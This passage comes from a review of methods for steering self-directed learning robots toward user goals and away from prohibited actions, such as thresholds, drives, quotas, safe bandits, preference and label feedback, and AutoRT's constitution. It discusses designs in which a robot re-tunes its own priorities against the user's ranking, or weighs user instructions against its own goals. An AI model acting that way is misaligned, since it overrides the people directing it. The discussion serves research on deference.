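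A threshold can cause problems even when the agent can reach it. Tercan and Prabhu describe a simple maze in which the agent's first aim is to reach the exit and its second is to avoid penalty squares. The standard algorithm for thresholds estimates the value of each move separately and discounts later rewards. If the exit is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, a move that leads to the exit two steps later has a value of 0.81. With the threshold at 1, the first aim counts as unmet until the last move, so the agent ignores the penalty squares on the way. Without discounting, every move has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to reach the exit.

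Their own algorithm adjusts the whole policy at once. It improves performance on the most important aim still below its threshold, and it accepts only changes that should not harm the aims ranked above it. In tests, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90% of the time when the first aim was to reach the exit, and 7 of 10 did when the first aim was to avoid penalties and the second was speed. So thresholds answer the objection in principle, but an agent trained with them may still fail to learn what the ranking requires.

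### Drives that rise again

A threshold on competence still doesn't ensure that the laundry gets done. Once a robot's competence reaches 0.90, it has met the threshold permanently, even if dirty clothes keep piling up. The threshold needs to apply to the state of the house.

Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a planning system for a simulated Mars rover that generates goals from motivations. The rover generates a goal to recharge when its battery falls below a set level, and a goal to take a panoramic picture when too much time has passed since the last one. Each motivation has an importance, which settles conflicts, so a rover with a low battery will recharge before it photographs an interesting rock. Scientists can also give the rover goals. These go to the same component as the goals the rover generates, but Coddington left open how that component should choose when there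 isn't time for everything.

Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, give each need a drive, a number for how far the robot is from satisfying it. The designer multiplies each drive by a coefficient, and the robot pursues the goal linked to the largest product. For the household robot, the laundry drive could be the fraction of the basket that is full. If its coefficient is 1 and curiosity stays at 0.5, the robot follows its curiosity until the basket is half full, then sorts the clothes. The drive drops to zero and climbs again during the week, so the robot returns to a task it mastered long ago, which no weight on learning progress could make it do.

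Romero and colleagues tested this on Baxter, a real two-armed robot. It had to assemble blocks, attend to two human operators and keep the room bright enough for its cameras. One operator wanted to inspect the finished pieces and the other to collect them. The robot already had the skills it needed, so the test covered only the choice between goals. The researchers compared seven sets of coefficients in runs of 400 time steps, with either operator, both or neither present.

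When assembly had a higher coefficient than satisfying people, the robot kept assembling and ignored the operators. When assembly ranked above keeping the room lit, the room became so dark that the robot put together only two pieces and showed none to the inspector. The sets of coefficients that worked ranked both light and people above assembly. The chosen set gave light a coefficient of 1.0, people 0.95 and assembly 0.85. With these coefficients, the robot twice interrupted what it was doing while an operator was present because the room was getting too dark. The first time, it switched on the lamp itself. By the second time, the researchers had removed the lamp's button, so the robot asked the operator for help. Interrupting was sensible, since the robot couldn't have served anyone in the dark, but under the same ranking it would also interrupt an urgent request to deal with the light.

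Romero and colleagues conclude that only the order of the coefficients matters, not their size. This is true of drives that are either fully on or fully off, as most of the main ones were in their test, but not of drives that vary by degrees. If the household robot's laundry drive is at 0.5 with a coefficient of 0.95, and its cup drive is at 0.6 with a coefficient of 0.85, the cup drive wins by 0.51 to 0.475 despite its lower rank.

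Choosing the coefficients by hand is laborious, so in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) had the robot adjust them itself. The coefficients all started at 0.5. Every 500 time steps, the robot could try a new random set, which it kept if its drives were better satisfied overall. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed from assembling pieces to assembling them and showing them to a supervisor, and the robot adapted its coefficients accordingly.

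This saves the designer work but makes the robot less deferential. The designer's coefficients are only a starting point, and the robot keeps whatever balance best satisfies all its drives. If a user ranked laundry above cups but cups were much quicker to finish, the search could reverse that order. To prevent that, the designer would have to restrict the search to coefficients that preserve the user's ranking.

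### Reserving a share of practice

Another way to stop one goal from crowding out the rest is to divide the agent's time among them. The exploration floor does this, but it gives every goal the same small share. A reserved share is a minimum that a person sets for particular goals.

In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) studied the rule for advertising, where an algorithm that maximises revenue may stop showing a job or housing advert to women. Each arm $i$ has a quota $r_i$, and after $t$ rounds the learner must have pulled it at least $r_i t$ times, rounded down. If an arm falls behind its quota, the learner pulls it, and otherwise an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the arm. With a quota of 0.30 for laundry, the household robot will have practised laundry at least 3 times after 10 sessions and at least 30 times after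 100.

Patil and colleagues prove that the quotas hold at every moment, whichever bandit algorithm makes the free choices. A designer could therefore add a quota to the CURIOUS rule without changing anything else, and it would still hold after the robot had mastered laundry. The proof applies only if each quota is smaller than an equal share, which is a third when there are three activities. A designer with only one goal to protect doesn't need the proof, because the robot can practise laundry in every second session.

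Reserving sessions for laundry steadily reduces learning. If cups bring 0.20 of progress per session and laundry 0.05, the robot loses 0.15 in each reserved session that it would have spent on cups. At a quota of 0.30, the average loss is up to 0.045 per session, and it doesn't shrink as the robot learns which activity is best. The user presumably thinks the laundry is worth this loss.

Free choices count towards the quota in this scheme. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) instead fixes in advance which rounds are reserved for each arm. With two arms and a minimum rate of a quarter, for example, the learner always pulls one arm in the first round of every four and the other in the third, and chooses freely in the second and fourth. A household robot on this timetable would do laundry in its scheduled sessions and could choose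 to do more in its free ones. The user would know when to expect the scheduled laundry.

A quota guarantees attempts but not results. Thirty sessions may be far too few to learn to sort delicates, or far more than one person's washing needs. A quota may also be impossible to meet. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019) studies quotas for arms that are sometimes unavailable, and calls a set of quotas feasible only if some policy could satisfy all of them. For example, if the house has dirty clothes on only two days out of seven and the robot has one session a day, no policy can devote 30% of the robot's sessions to laundry.

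### When the robot has to find out what is unsafe

Removal works for the cabinet because the user knows in advance that it is off limits. But perhaps nobody knows in advance how fast this robot can carry this set of cups without dropping one. Constrained bandits handle such cases by giving each option an unknown cost as well as an unknown reward. The learner tries to maximize its reward while keeping the expected cost of every choice below a limit $\tau$.

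*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) proposes an algorithm that uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. Each round has three steps.

1. It works out the range of rewards and costs that each option might have, given the results so far.
2. It discards every option whose highest plausible cost exceeds the limit.
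3. From the rest, it picks the option with the highest plausible reward.

At the start there are no results, so without further information the second step may discard everything. The learner needs at least one option that it already knows to be safe, such as carrying cups at a crawl. By going slightly faster each time, it learns how the risk grows with speed and gradually extends the range it can trust. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the regret grows roughly in proportion to

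$$\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\,\sqrt{T}$$

where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and cost of the safe option. If the limit is 0.10, a safe option with a cost of 0.08 makes the problem about four times as hard as one with a cost of 0.02, because it leaves a quarter of the room for experiment.

The safe option doesn't have to be useful. *Safety by Design* (2026) studies problems in which the cost grows with the size of the action, so doing nothing has zero cost and is safe. It also limits, with high probability, the cost that actually occurs, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues limit the expected cost. This difference matters when carrying cups, because a speed with an acceptable average cost can still occasionally break a favourite mug.

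All this depends on options that resemble one another. The robot can learn something about carrying cups faster by carrying them slowly, but stacking cups won't help it learn what happens when it opens a cupboard. Pacchiano and colleagues note that when the options are unrelated, knowing one safe option is not enough to keep every round within the limit, since the learner can discover an option's cost only by trying it. By choosing at random, it can guarantee only that the average cost stays within the limit. If stacking cups has a cost of 0, the worst possible cost is 1 and the limit is 0.10, the robot can try the unknown activity one time in ten.

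*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that guarantees of zero violations generally rely on two assumptions of this kind: a bound on how bad any single step can be, and a fallback that satisfies the constraint by a known margin. By the calculation above, a robot that opened the medicine cabinet in one session out of ten would still meet its constraint, so an average is the wrong standard for mistakes that can't be undone.

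A learner with no known safe option can instead tolerate some violations early on. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call the two approaches hard and soft enforcement. Hard enforcement means no violations, with high probability, and is possible only if the learner starts with a known safe action. Soft enforcement needs no such knowledge and requires only that the total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Cautious rounds don't offset bad ones in this total, although they would under a yearly budget.

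The algorithms for soft enforcement keep both regret and total violation growing at about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Without a known safe action, no algorithm can keep both below that rate. Leaving out constants, the total violation would be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the total keeps rising. That may be acceptable when each violation is minor, such as a creased shirt.

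These proofs mostly cover options whose rewards and costs stay fixed, but learning progress changes over time. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) allows the constraints to change slowly and still achieves zero violations, but it also assumes a known safe starting point, because otherwise the first choice might be unsafe.

A related family of methods protects a level of service. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The company has a default design with a known average reward $\mu_0$. The learner must ensure that after every round $t$, its total expected reward is at least

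$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in this case. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that ordinary UCB would pull. It then checks whether the total would stay above the minimum even if that arm and the earlier ones turned out as badly as the evidence allows. If so, it pulls the arm, and if not, it goes back to the default.

For the household robot, the default could be the laundry routine its user already relies on. Suppose a session of laundry is worth 1 to the user, a failed experiment is worth nothing, and the robot may lose at most 10% of the default's value. Each session then puts 0.1 in reserve and each failure uses up 0.9, so the robot has to do nine sessions before its first experiment. Wu and colleagues show that this caution adds a penalty to the regret that is proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so allowing a 5% loss instead of 10% doubles the penalty.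 They also prove that some such penalty is unavoidable. In their simulations, the algorithm eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version in which every round must earn at least $1-\alpha$ of the default reward. The robot could not use earlier useful work to offset an experiment, and could try only activities that it already expected to be worth at least 0.9 to its user. That would rule out most of the free practice that an autotelic agent is built to do. The version with a running total leaves room for practice, but it measures only how much useful work the robot has done. After nine good sessions of laundry, it would let the robot spend the tenth on the medicine cabinet unless the designer had already taken the cabinet off the list.

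## Does steering self-directed learning work in experiments?

In most experiments so far, steering has made agents better at what people wanted them to learn. It has also made them less likely to do what people wanted them to avoid, though it hasn't always stopped them. Most of these agents were simulated, and many of the experiments used formulas in place of human users.

### Pointing a robot at the right objects

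Cartoni and colleagues built purpose-directed open-ended learning (POEL), a system that concentrates a robot's practice on whatever the user mentions, to keep the robot from spreading its practice too thinly. They based it on LEXA, an earlier system that trains two policies. One explores by seeking out actions with uncertain results, where uncertainty is measured by how much several predictors disagree about the result. The other is goal-conditioned and learns to recreate scenes that the robot has stored as images.

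POEL adds the user's purpose in five steps.

1. The user says something like "learn to manipulate blue objects", and speech recognition turns it into text.
2. An object detector lists the objects on the table and their positions.
3. A language model reads the purpose and the list, and picks out the relevant objects.
4. The arm starts its practice near one of those objects.
5. While exploring, the robot earns the sum of three equally weighted rewards:

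$$r = r_{\text{curiosity}} + r_{\text{near}} + r_{\text{lifted}}$$

The first term is LEXA's reward for disagreement among the predictors. The second is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when that object is at least 5 centimetres higher than where it started. Both are 0 otherwise. Because POEL adds the last two terms to the curiosity reward, the robot can still receive them when it has nothing left to learn about an object.

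The test used a simulated robot arm at a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. Some robots received a purpose about blue objects and others received one about green objects, so the red cube was always a distraction. After the practice phase, the researchers set 24 goals: 6 were arm postures, 2 were to reach a cube, 8 were to push one, and 8 were to pick one up and place it in a box. Half of the cube goals involved the blue cube and half the green one.

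POEL clearly did better than LEXA on goals involving the cube that the user had mentioned. It learned to pick that cube up and put it in a box, which LEXA had not begun to learn, but it did somewhat worse on the other cube. The two did about equally well on postures, where the purpose made no difference. A user who mainly wants laundry done would hope for this tradeoff, since a robot with limited practice time has to neglect something.

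The success at placing cubes is partly unsurprising, because POEL rewards lifting, which is half of the task. But the robot also improved at pushing cubes and dropping them into a box, which POEL doesn't reward. POEL also did better than ALAN, a successor to LEXA that starts the gripper near objects and rewards changes to the surroundings, so starting near objects in general doesn't explain the whole gain. But ALAN's code isn't available, so Cartoni and colleagues had to write their own version, which may be weaker than the original.

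Each condition had only three runs, except LEXA, which had nine. The experiments also did not test POEL's starting position separately from its rewards, so either might account for most of the improvement. The language model's task was easy, since finding the blue cube in a short list takes little understanding. A request to "help with the laundry" would be harder, because the model would have to decide whether a curtain counts as laundry.

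A robot can also infer relevance from what its user has rewarded before. In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli, Romero and colleagues (2025) added a bias to an existing robot architecture called H-GRAIL. The bias favours goals that share features with previously rewarded states, even if the goals themselves have not yet earned a reward. If the user was pleased to find wool in the left basket, the household robot would become more likely to try other goals involving wool or baskets.

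Morelli and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional grid world and on a real robot, each with several settings. The biased agents collected more of the rewards that mattered to the user than agents with intrinsic motivation alone, especially where there were many distracting goals. They could still discover things on their own. The method's weakness is that similar features don't always mean similar value. A laundry cupboard and a medicine cabinet both have white doors and hinges, so a reward for opening the first could make the second more attractive to the robot. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a purpose limits the contexts in which a robot works, but nobody can fully anticipate what it will learn there.

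### Skipping dull goals

Before these robots, researchers had used language models to narrow an agent's choice of goals without consulting any particular user. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop agents from wasting time on endless variations of things they could already do. Their example is an agent that keeps putting silverware into slightly new arrangements. Each arrangement is learnable, so an agent guided only by learning progress could continue indefinitely.

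OMNI first calculates a weight for each task from absolute learning progress. It then gives a language model the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to predict which others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model classifies as boring by 0.001. A boring task with learning progress of 0.20 gets a weight of 0.0002, so the agent attempts it one-fifth as often as an interesting task with progress of 0.001.

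The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that changed only the quantity, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The figures below are medians over ten runs.

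| Rule for choosing tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and OMNI's filter | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The filtered agents also learned more of the *boring* tasks, although they seldom practised them. Practice at collecting wood evidently helped them learn to collect seven pieces. A second game, BabyAI, had 1,364 tasks made up of sequences of instructions. Agents learned one of these when tasks were chosen at random, four with learning progress and eight with the filter.

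Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an ideal filter they made themselves, and the agents did almost equally well with either. The model's judgments of what was boring therefore largely matched the researchers' own. Filtering still helped when they filled the game with other kinds of dull task, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood".

But a task can be useful without being interesting. Most household work is a small variation on something the robot has done before. A language model asked what people find interesting might well mark this week's laundry as a repeat of last week's, and OMNI would then cut the task's weight by a factor of a thousand. The silverware example has the same problem, because a user who gives dinner parties may want a robot that can lay the table in many slightly different ways. OMNI makes agents defer to a general human sense of what is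 worth learning, and the user has no way to disagree with it.

In a later part of the same work, the language model generated tasks in a simulated kitchen as well as filtering them, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. These agents learned more tasks than agents given randomly generated ones. However, the comparison is less impressive because most of the random tasks were too difficult. One required breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread.

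The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), goes further by having a language model write the code for whole new environments along with the tasks in them. The model is given only a few related earlier tasks when it generates a new one, because the full archive would not fit in its input. The system therefore compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive afterwards, to check whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The rationale is that judging a task is often easier for a model than inventing a good one. *OMNI-EPIC* uses this check to judge whether tasks are interesting, though a designer could also build a user's wishes into it.

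### Learning from choices and labels

A user may find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to describe it. Several experiments rely on this to guide *skill discovery*, a form of self-directed learning in which the agent learns a range of distinct behaviours, or skills, without a list of goals. Each skill has a code, $z$, that selects it when given to the policy.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, added human preferences to this process. Their system, HaSD, rewards the agent at each step with

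$$r = \alpha\,\hat r(s,a) + \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

The second term rewards diversity. The function $\phi$ places each situation on a learned map, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, and $z$ is a direction on the map. An agent performing the "north" skill earns reward for moving north, so different values of $z$ take it to different places.

The first term comes from preference-based reward learning. The system fits $\hat r$ to a person's choices between pairs of short clips, on the assumption that the person prefers the first clip with probability

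$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that $\hat r$ gives to the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until its predictions match the choices.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the preferences count. At zero, the agent ignores them and seeks only diversity. As $\alpha$ rises, its skills match the person's preferences more closely but become less diverse. Since nobody knows the best balance beforehand, the researchers also trained a version of the agent that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can adjust $\alpha$ after training without giving more feedback. This worked for values between those the agent had trained on but failed outside that range.

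The main test used a simulated agent in a circular room with four hazardous areas. After the agent learned its skills, a separate controller had to combine them to reach random targets. The controller earned reward only for arriving and had no information about the hazards, so any caution had to come from the skills. The table shows averages over nine runs with different random seeds.

| Training of the skills | Targets reached | Safety cost |
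|---|---|---|
| Diversity only (a method called LSD) | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| Diversity and preferences together (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| The simulated person's exact reward first, then diversity | 75.6% | 9.49 |

HaSD reduced the safety cost by 44% and reached almost as many targets. Putting preferences first reduced the safety cost further, but the resulting skills covered too little of the room, and the agent missed nearly a third of its targets. This result favours balancing diversity and preferences over strictly ranking them, at least for users who can tolerate the agent spending some time in the hazards. A user worried about pills on the floor might choose the preferences-first method (third row).

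The formula used in place of a person helps explain why the cost never came near zero. At each step, the agent's score was its distance from its starting point plus the length of its latest move, minus 1 if it was in a hazardous area. A shortcut that takes one step through a hazard therefore loses 1 point, but it gains 2 if it leaves the agent 0.1 units further out for the next 20 steps. The formula discouraged entering hazards but did not rule it out. In a later test, the researchers raised the penalty to 100.

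People can also use the same method to tell the agent what they want it to learn. In a simulated room with a box, the preference was for moving the box as far as possible. For all five types of robot tested, HaSD's skills pushed the box over more of the floor than skills learned for diversity alone.

HaSD improved on the same researchers' *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023), which used preferences to restrict the agent to desirable regions. But an agent can reach a desirable region in an undesirable way. For example, a robot might deliver a glass of water to the right table but carry it there on its back. HaSD therefore learns from preferences about the whole route as well as the destination.

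HaSD needs a lot of feedback to align its skills with the user's preferences. With only 40 choices between pairs of clips, its skills were about as poorly aligned as those of an agent that had received no feedback. These choices also become less informative when the user wants several kinds of skill. If one clip shows folding and the other sorting, a preference for sorting doesn't mean that folding is useless.

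For this reason, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaces choices with labels. A person looks at one stretch of behaviour and either names its type, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. The system, SRSD, learns to predict these labels and rewards the agent for behaviour that would get a relevant one. It also divides the agent's skills equally among the relevant types, because the easiest type would otherwise tend to take over. This is similar to reserving a share of practice, except that it reserves a share of the skills.

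The researchers compared the two kinds of feedback in a simulated room, where each type was a journey to a different sector. The agent covered the sectors much less well with preferences once there were four, but with labels it still covered them fairly evenly when there were sixteen. SRSD also tended to do better than HaSD on four simulated walking and running robots. The difference was statistically clear after further training on specific tasks, but not when the researchers tested the skills without that training.

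SRSD also made better use of a small number of labels than HaSD did. With 40 labels, it still did better on the robots than a method without human feedback, whereas 40 choices had not helped HaSD in its own test. This may be partly because SRSD uses its own predictions to pick a balanced set of behaviour for labelling. When it did so, more than half of the samples were relevant on every robot. When it picked at random, only 2% of the samples from a one-legged hopping robot were relevant.

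### Avoiding what people rule out

Left to seek diversity, a simulated cheetah robot discovers that it can travel by somersaulting, which would soon wreck a real machine. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, used this as a test of whether a short written instruction can keep an agent from learning something. Their method, FoG, multiplies the reward for diversity by a score:

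$$r = f(s')\, r_{\text{skill}}$$

The score $f(s')$ is 1 if the state that the robot reaches is desirable and, in their main tests, 0 if it is not.

When the robot's sensors report exact positions and angles, a language model writes the scoring rule as code. For the cheetah, the model correctly identified which number gave the body's angle and set the limit at 90 degrees. When the robot sees only images, a vision-language model compares each image with two descriptions, "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", and the score depends on which one matches better.

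In the image version, a standard method called METRA flipped the cheetah in over 70% of episodes. Of the seven methods that discovered a wide range of movements or were designed to, FoG flipped it least often, and it covered about as much ground as METRA. Three of the others also rarely flipped it, but only because they barely moved. One of those three used a hand-written reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. A low number of violations therefore means little unless the agent learned something.

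The researchers also tried *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), a method that learns from videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour, but the agent still flipped in more than 35% of episodes. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier trained on the videos gave high scores to some undesirable movements it had never seen, and that it was using the colour of the ground to tell good behaviour from bad. A household robot could make the same mistake if every video of forbidden behaviour took place in the bathroom.

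In another test, part of the ground counted as hazardous. FoG's agents moved mostly towards the safe part, but here the hand-written rule did best, and in one environment it kept the agent out of the hazardous area completely. This makes sense because an area is easier to define with coordinates than a bad posture is. A designer who can state a prohibition exactly has little reason to have a model interpret a description of it.

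Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, all in simulation. A score of zero removes the reward for a forbidden state but doesn't penalize the agent for being in it, so a robot might still open the medicine cabinet on its way to the towels.

### Physical robots and real people

In *AutoRT*, the largest trial on physical robots, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) sent robots around four office buildings to collect training data. Each robot had wheels, an arm and a camera. It drove to a promising spot, where a vision-language model described the scene and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects there. Over seven months, the researchers used 53 robots, sometimes more than 20 at once, and collected about 77,000 episodes with over 6,650 different instructions.

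People steered the robots with a written "constitution". Some of its rules were general ones for how robots should treat people, adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others required the robots to stay away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, or described the machine's limits, such as having only one arm. The language model received these rules when it proposed tasks, and again in a separate step when it either assigned each task to a suitable controller or rejected it with a reason.

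This two-step filter resembles removing goals from a list, except that it works on goals nobody has listed. But a language model can misapply a rule in either step, and Ahn and colleagues warn that even well-prompted models do not guarantee safety. They therefore added conventional safety controls, and each person supervised three to five of the mobile robots.

The trial is better evidence about choosing goals than about learning to achieve them. A fixed script for picking things up handled 95% of the episodes and succeeded 21% of the time. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 82% of the time, and a learned controller succeeded 4.7% of the time. The robots did not choose tasks based on their learning progress. The researchers later used the data to improve a separate robot model.

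In tests closer to the Purpose framework, the robots do learn from a person's aims, but on a much smaller scale. In *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*, Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues tested an early version of the system that turns a conversation into missions and drives. A simulated robot had to put a red cylinder in a basket. It already knew how to pick up the cylinder, put it down and press a button to bring it within reach, so it only had to learn the right order. It settled on an efficient sequence after about ten repetitions and succeeded at least 99% of the time. Most failures occurred when an object left the camera's view.

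Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues then tried a similar task on a physical robot in 2026. The robot's behaviour was more direct than they would have expected from novelty alone, which suggests the drives were guiding it. The translation from words to drives was less consistent across the two studies. In the earlier study, 94% of the drives for stacking cylinders were valid, compared with 76% of those for sorting them. In the later one, sorting went very well and stacking did much worse. The two studies may have counted failures slightly differently, and with so few tasks it's hard to say which kinds of request the system can handle.

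Even fewer experiments involve real users than real robots. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote the vague requests themselves. In the tests of HaSD and SRSD, formulas produced most of the feedback, and the researchers gave the rest. For HaSD, they made 1,400 choices in an hour, which the system used to build a simulated person, and the results were similar to those with the original formula, though noisier. For SRSD, they gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes while the agent was training, and it learned much the same skills as it had from simulated labels.

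Those labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this partly to random error and partly to the formula, which could differ from human judgement when, for example, a path ended just outside its target. The agent still learned the skills despite that much disagreement, in a simple room with four types of behaviour. But a formula that disagrees with people this often is a poor substitute for a user in judging whether a robot has obeyed a prohibition.

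The labelling speed may not carry over either. In both studies, the researchers needed less than three seconds per choice, because a still picture could show the agent's path. Judging how a robot handles clothes would require video. If each choice meant watching two ten-second clips, 1,400 choices would take nearly eight hours.

### Dropping a goal when asked

The table shows which kinds of deference these experiments examined.

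| Experiment | Relevance | Prohibition | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| POEL | Skill with the cube the user mentioned | Not tested | Simulation |
| Morelli and colleagues | Rewards the user cared about | Not tested | Grid world and physical robot |
| OMNI | Tasks that people in general find interesting | Not tested | Games and a simulated kitchen |
| HaSD | Pushing a box | Hazardous areas | Simulation |
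| SRSD | Types of behaviour that a person labelled as relevant | Not tested | Simulation |
| FoG | Poses such as "stretched" | Flipping over and hazardous areas | Simulation |
| AutoRT | Tasks that matched instructions | Suitability of the tasks proposed | Physical robots |
| Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues | Tasks agreed in conversation | Not tested | Simulation and physical robot |

The table has no column for precedence because none of these experiments measured whether an agent would abandon its own goal when a person gave it another. In the tests of POEL and HaSD, the agents practised first and received their goals afterwards. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' robot had several missions with different weights, but they were all steps towards a single purpose, so the robot never had to choose between its user's aim and its own.

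AutoRT gave human commands something similar to precedence. Its constitution had a space for an optional human command, which the robot was to follow if given, and Ahn and colleagues found that they could direct the robots towards particular kinds of task. The command affected which tasks the language model proposed next, but it did not interrupt a task already under way.

The Baxter robot that Romero and colleagues tested came closer, because it could leave its assembly work to attend to a person. But it had already finished learning, so it never had to give up something it was still curious about.

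## When should the agent ask, yield or stop?

A person can teach a robot to choose goals while it learns, as parents do with children, instead of programming a rule for choosing them. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) call an agent autotelic if it chooses its own goals, and teachable if people can influence those choices through ordinary teaching. They point out that an agent that decided everything itself, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Their model is guided play, in which a child explores freely and an adult steps in now and then. They cite education research suggesting that children learn more this way than from step-by-step instruction or from playing alone.

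IMAGINE, one of the agents Sigaud and colleagues describe, learns from a simulated tutor who comments on what it has just done. If the tutor says it has grasped a red rose, the agent treats grasping a red rose as a goal it could pursue again. This is an efficient way to teach an agent what humans think is worth doing, but it could go wrong with prohibitions. If a user cried "You opened the medicine cabinet!", a household robot might adopt opening the cabinet as a goal. Sigaud and colleagues say it is still an open problem how an agent could learn to tell approval from disapproval when people express it through attitude or nuance.

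### A partner who suggests goals

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) tested guided play on a simulated robot arm with five blocks. Each goal was an arrangement of the blocks, defined by which ones were close together and which were on top of which. About 70,000 arrangements were physically possible. The agent chose its own goal in most episodes, but a simulated partner chose it in others. The partner was a program with a map of the possible arrangements and a list of those the agent had already found. It helped in three steps.

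1. The partner proposed a *frontier* goal, which the agent had already found and which was one block's move away from something new. A stack of three is an example.
2. If the agent built that, the partner proposed the new arrangement, called the *beyond* goal, such as a stack of four.
3. If the agent failed at the beyond goal, it stored the pair of goals and practised them later without the partner.

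Agents without a partner never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. They came across some other hard arrangements, such as a small pyramid beside a stack of two, but couldn't learn to build them reliably. Agents did significantly better when a partner chose the goals in just one episode in a thousand, and with one in five hundred they mastered every class of arrangement in the test. More help made them learn faster up to a point, but agents with a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than agents whose partner chose every goal. When the partner took part in 20% of episodes, it ran out of new goals to suggest after about 30% of the training, and the agent continued alone.

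A partner's help in one episode in five hundred was enough because the agents stored failed proposals and practised them afterwards. Agents that had equally rare help but did not do this practice struggled to master the full range.

Agents that chose among groups of goals by learning progress did better than agents that chose at random, but worse than agents that got occasional help from the partner. *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* (Akakzia, 2022) explains that a rule based on progress stops choosing stacks of three once the agent has mastered them, even though the agent needs a stack of three to build a stack of four.

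These results come from five simulated runs per condition, with a partner that never made a mistake and described goals in the agent's internal code. A person would find that code tedious to use, because it requires specifying how every pair of blocks should be related. The partner also tried to help the agent master as many arrangements as possible and had no preferences of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how well a user could steer an agent towards laundry at the expense of cups.

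An agent could be free to ignore a proposal. Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, describes systems that check whether a goal from outside fits the goals they already have. Sigaud and colleagues note that the agent in *Help Me Explore* pursued every suggestion immediately. They want future agents to weigh suggestions against their own goals, so that some agents would be more teachable than others, as children are. That would be harmless if the suggestion were to build a taller tower, but a user who tells the robot to leave the cabinet alone doesn't want it to weigh that instruction against its own goals.

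### Letting the agent decide when to ask

In the same thesis, Akakzia let the agent decide when to call on its partner. The agent estimated its absolute learning progress on every goal it had found, took the average $\overline{ALP}$, and asked for help with probability

$$e^{-\beta\,\overline{ALP}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $\beta = 50$, an agent whose average progress is 0.10 asks in fewer than one episode in a hundred. If the average falls to 0.02, it asks in more than a third of episodes, and if progress stops completely it always asks. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more reluctant to ask.

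| Agent | Episodes with the partner | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Partner chooses every goal | 100% | 0.81 |
| $\beta = 20$ | 52% | 0.92 |
| $\beta = 50$ | 7% | 0.93 |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.5% | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 200$ | 0.001% | 0.72 |
| No partner | 0 | 0.75 |

The amount of help clearly mattered, but its timing mattered much less. Agents that asked at random, at fixed rates that gave them about as much help as the agent that chose when to ask, reached success rates of 0.91 or 0.92. The agent that chose when to ask did build stacks of five more often during training, averaging 106 times compared with 71 for random asking with about the same amount of help.

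Outside goals can help even without a clever partner to choose them. In another of Akakzia's experiments, a simulated arm had to move a block to target positions, some of them in mid-air. Agents that practised only positions they had already reached succeeded at 63% of the test targets, compared with 99% for agents that got half of their practice goals at random from an outside program. Outside goals made no clear difference in a task where a robotic hand turned an egg-shaped object, because almost any finger movement already produced new positions.

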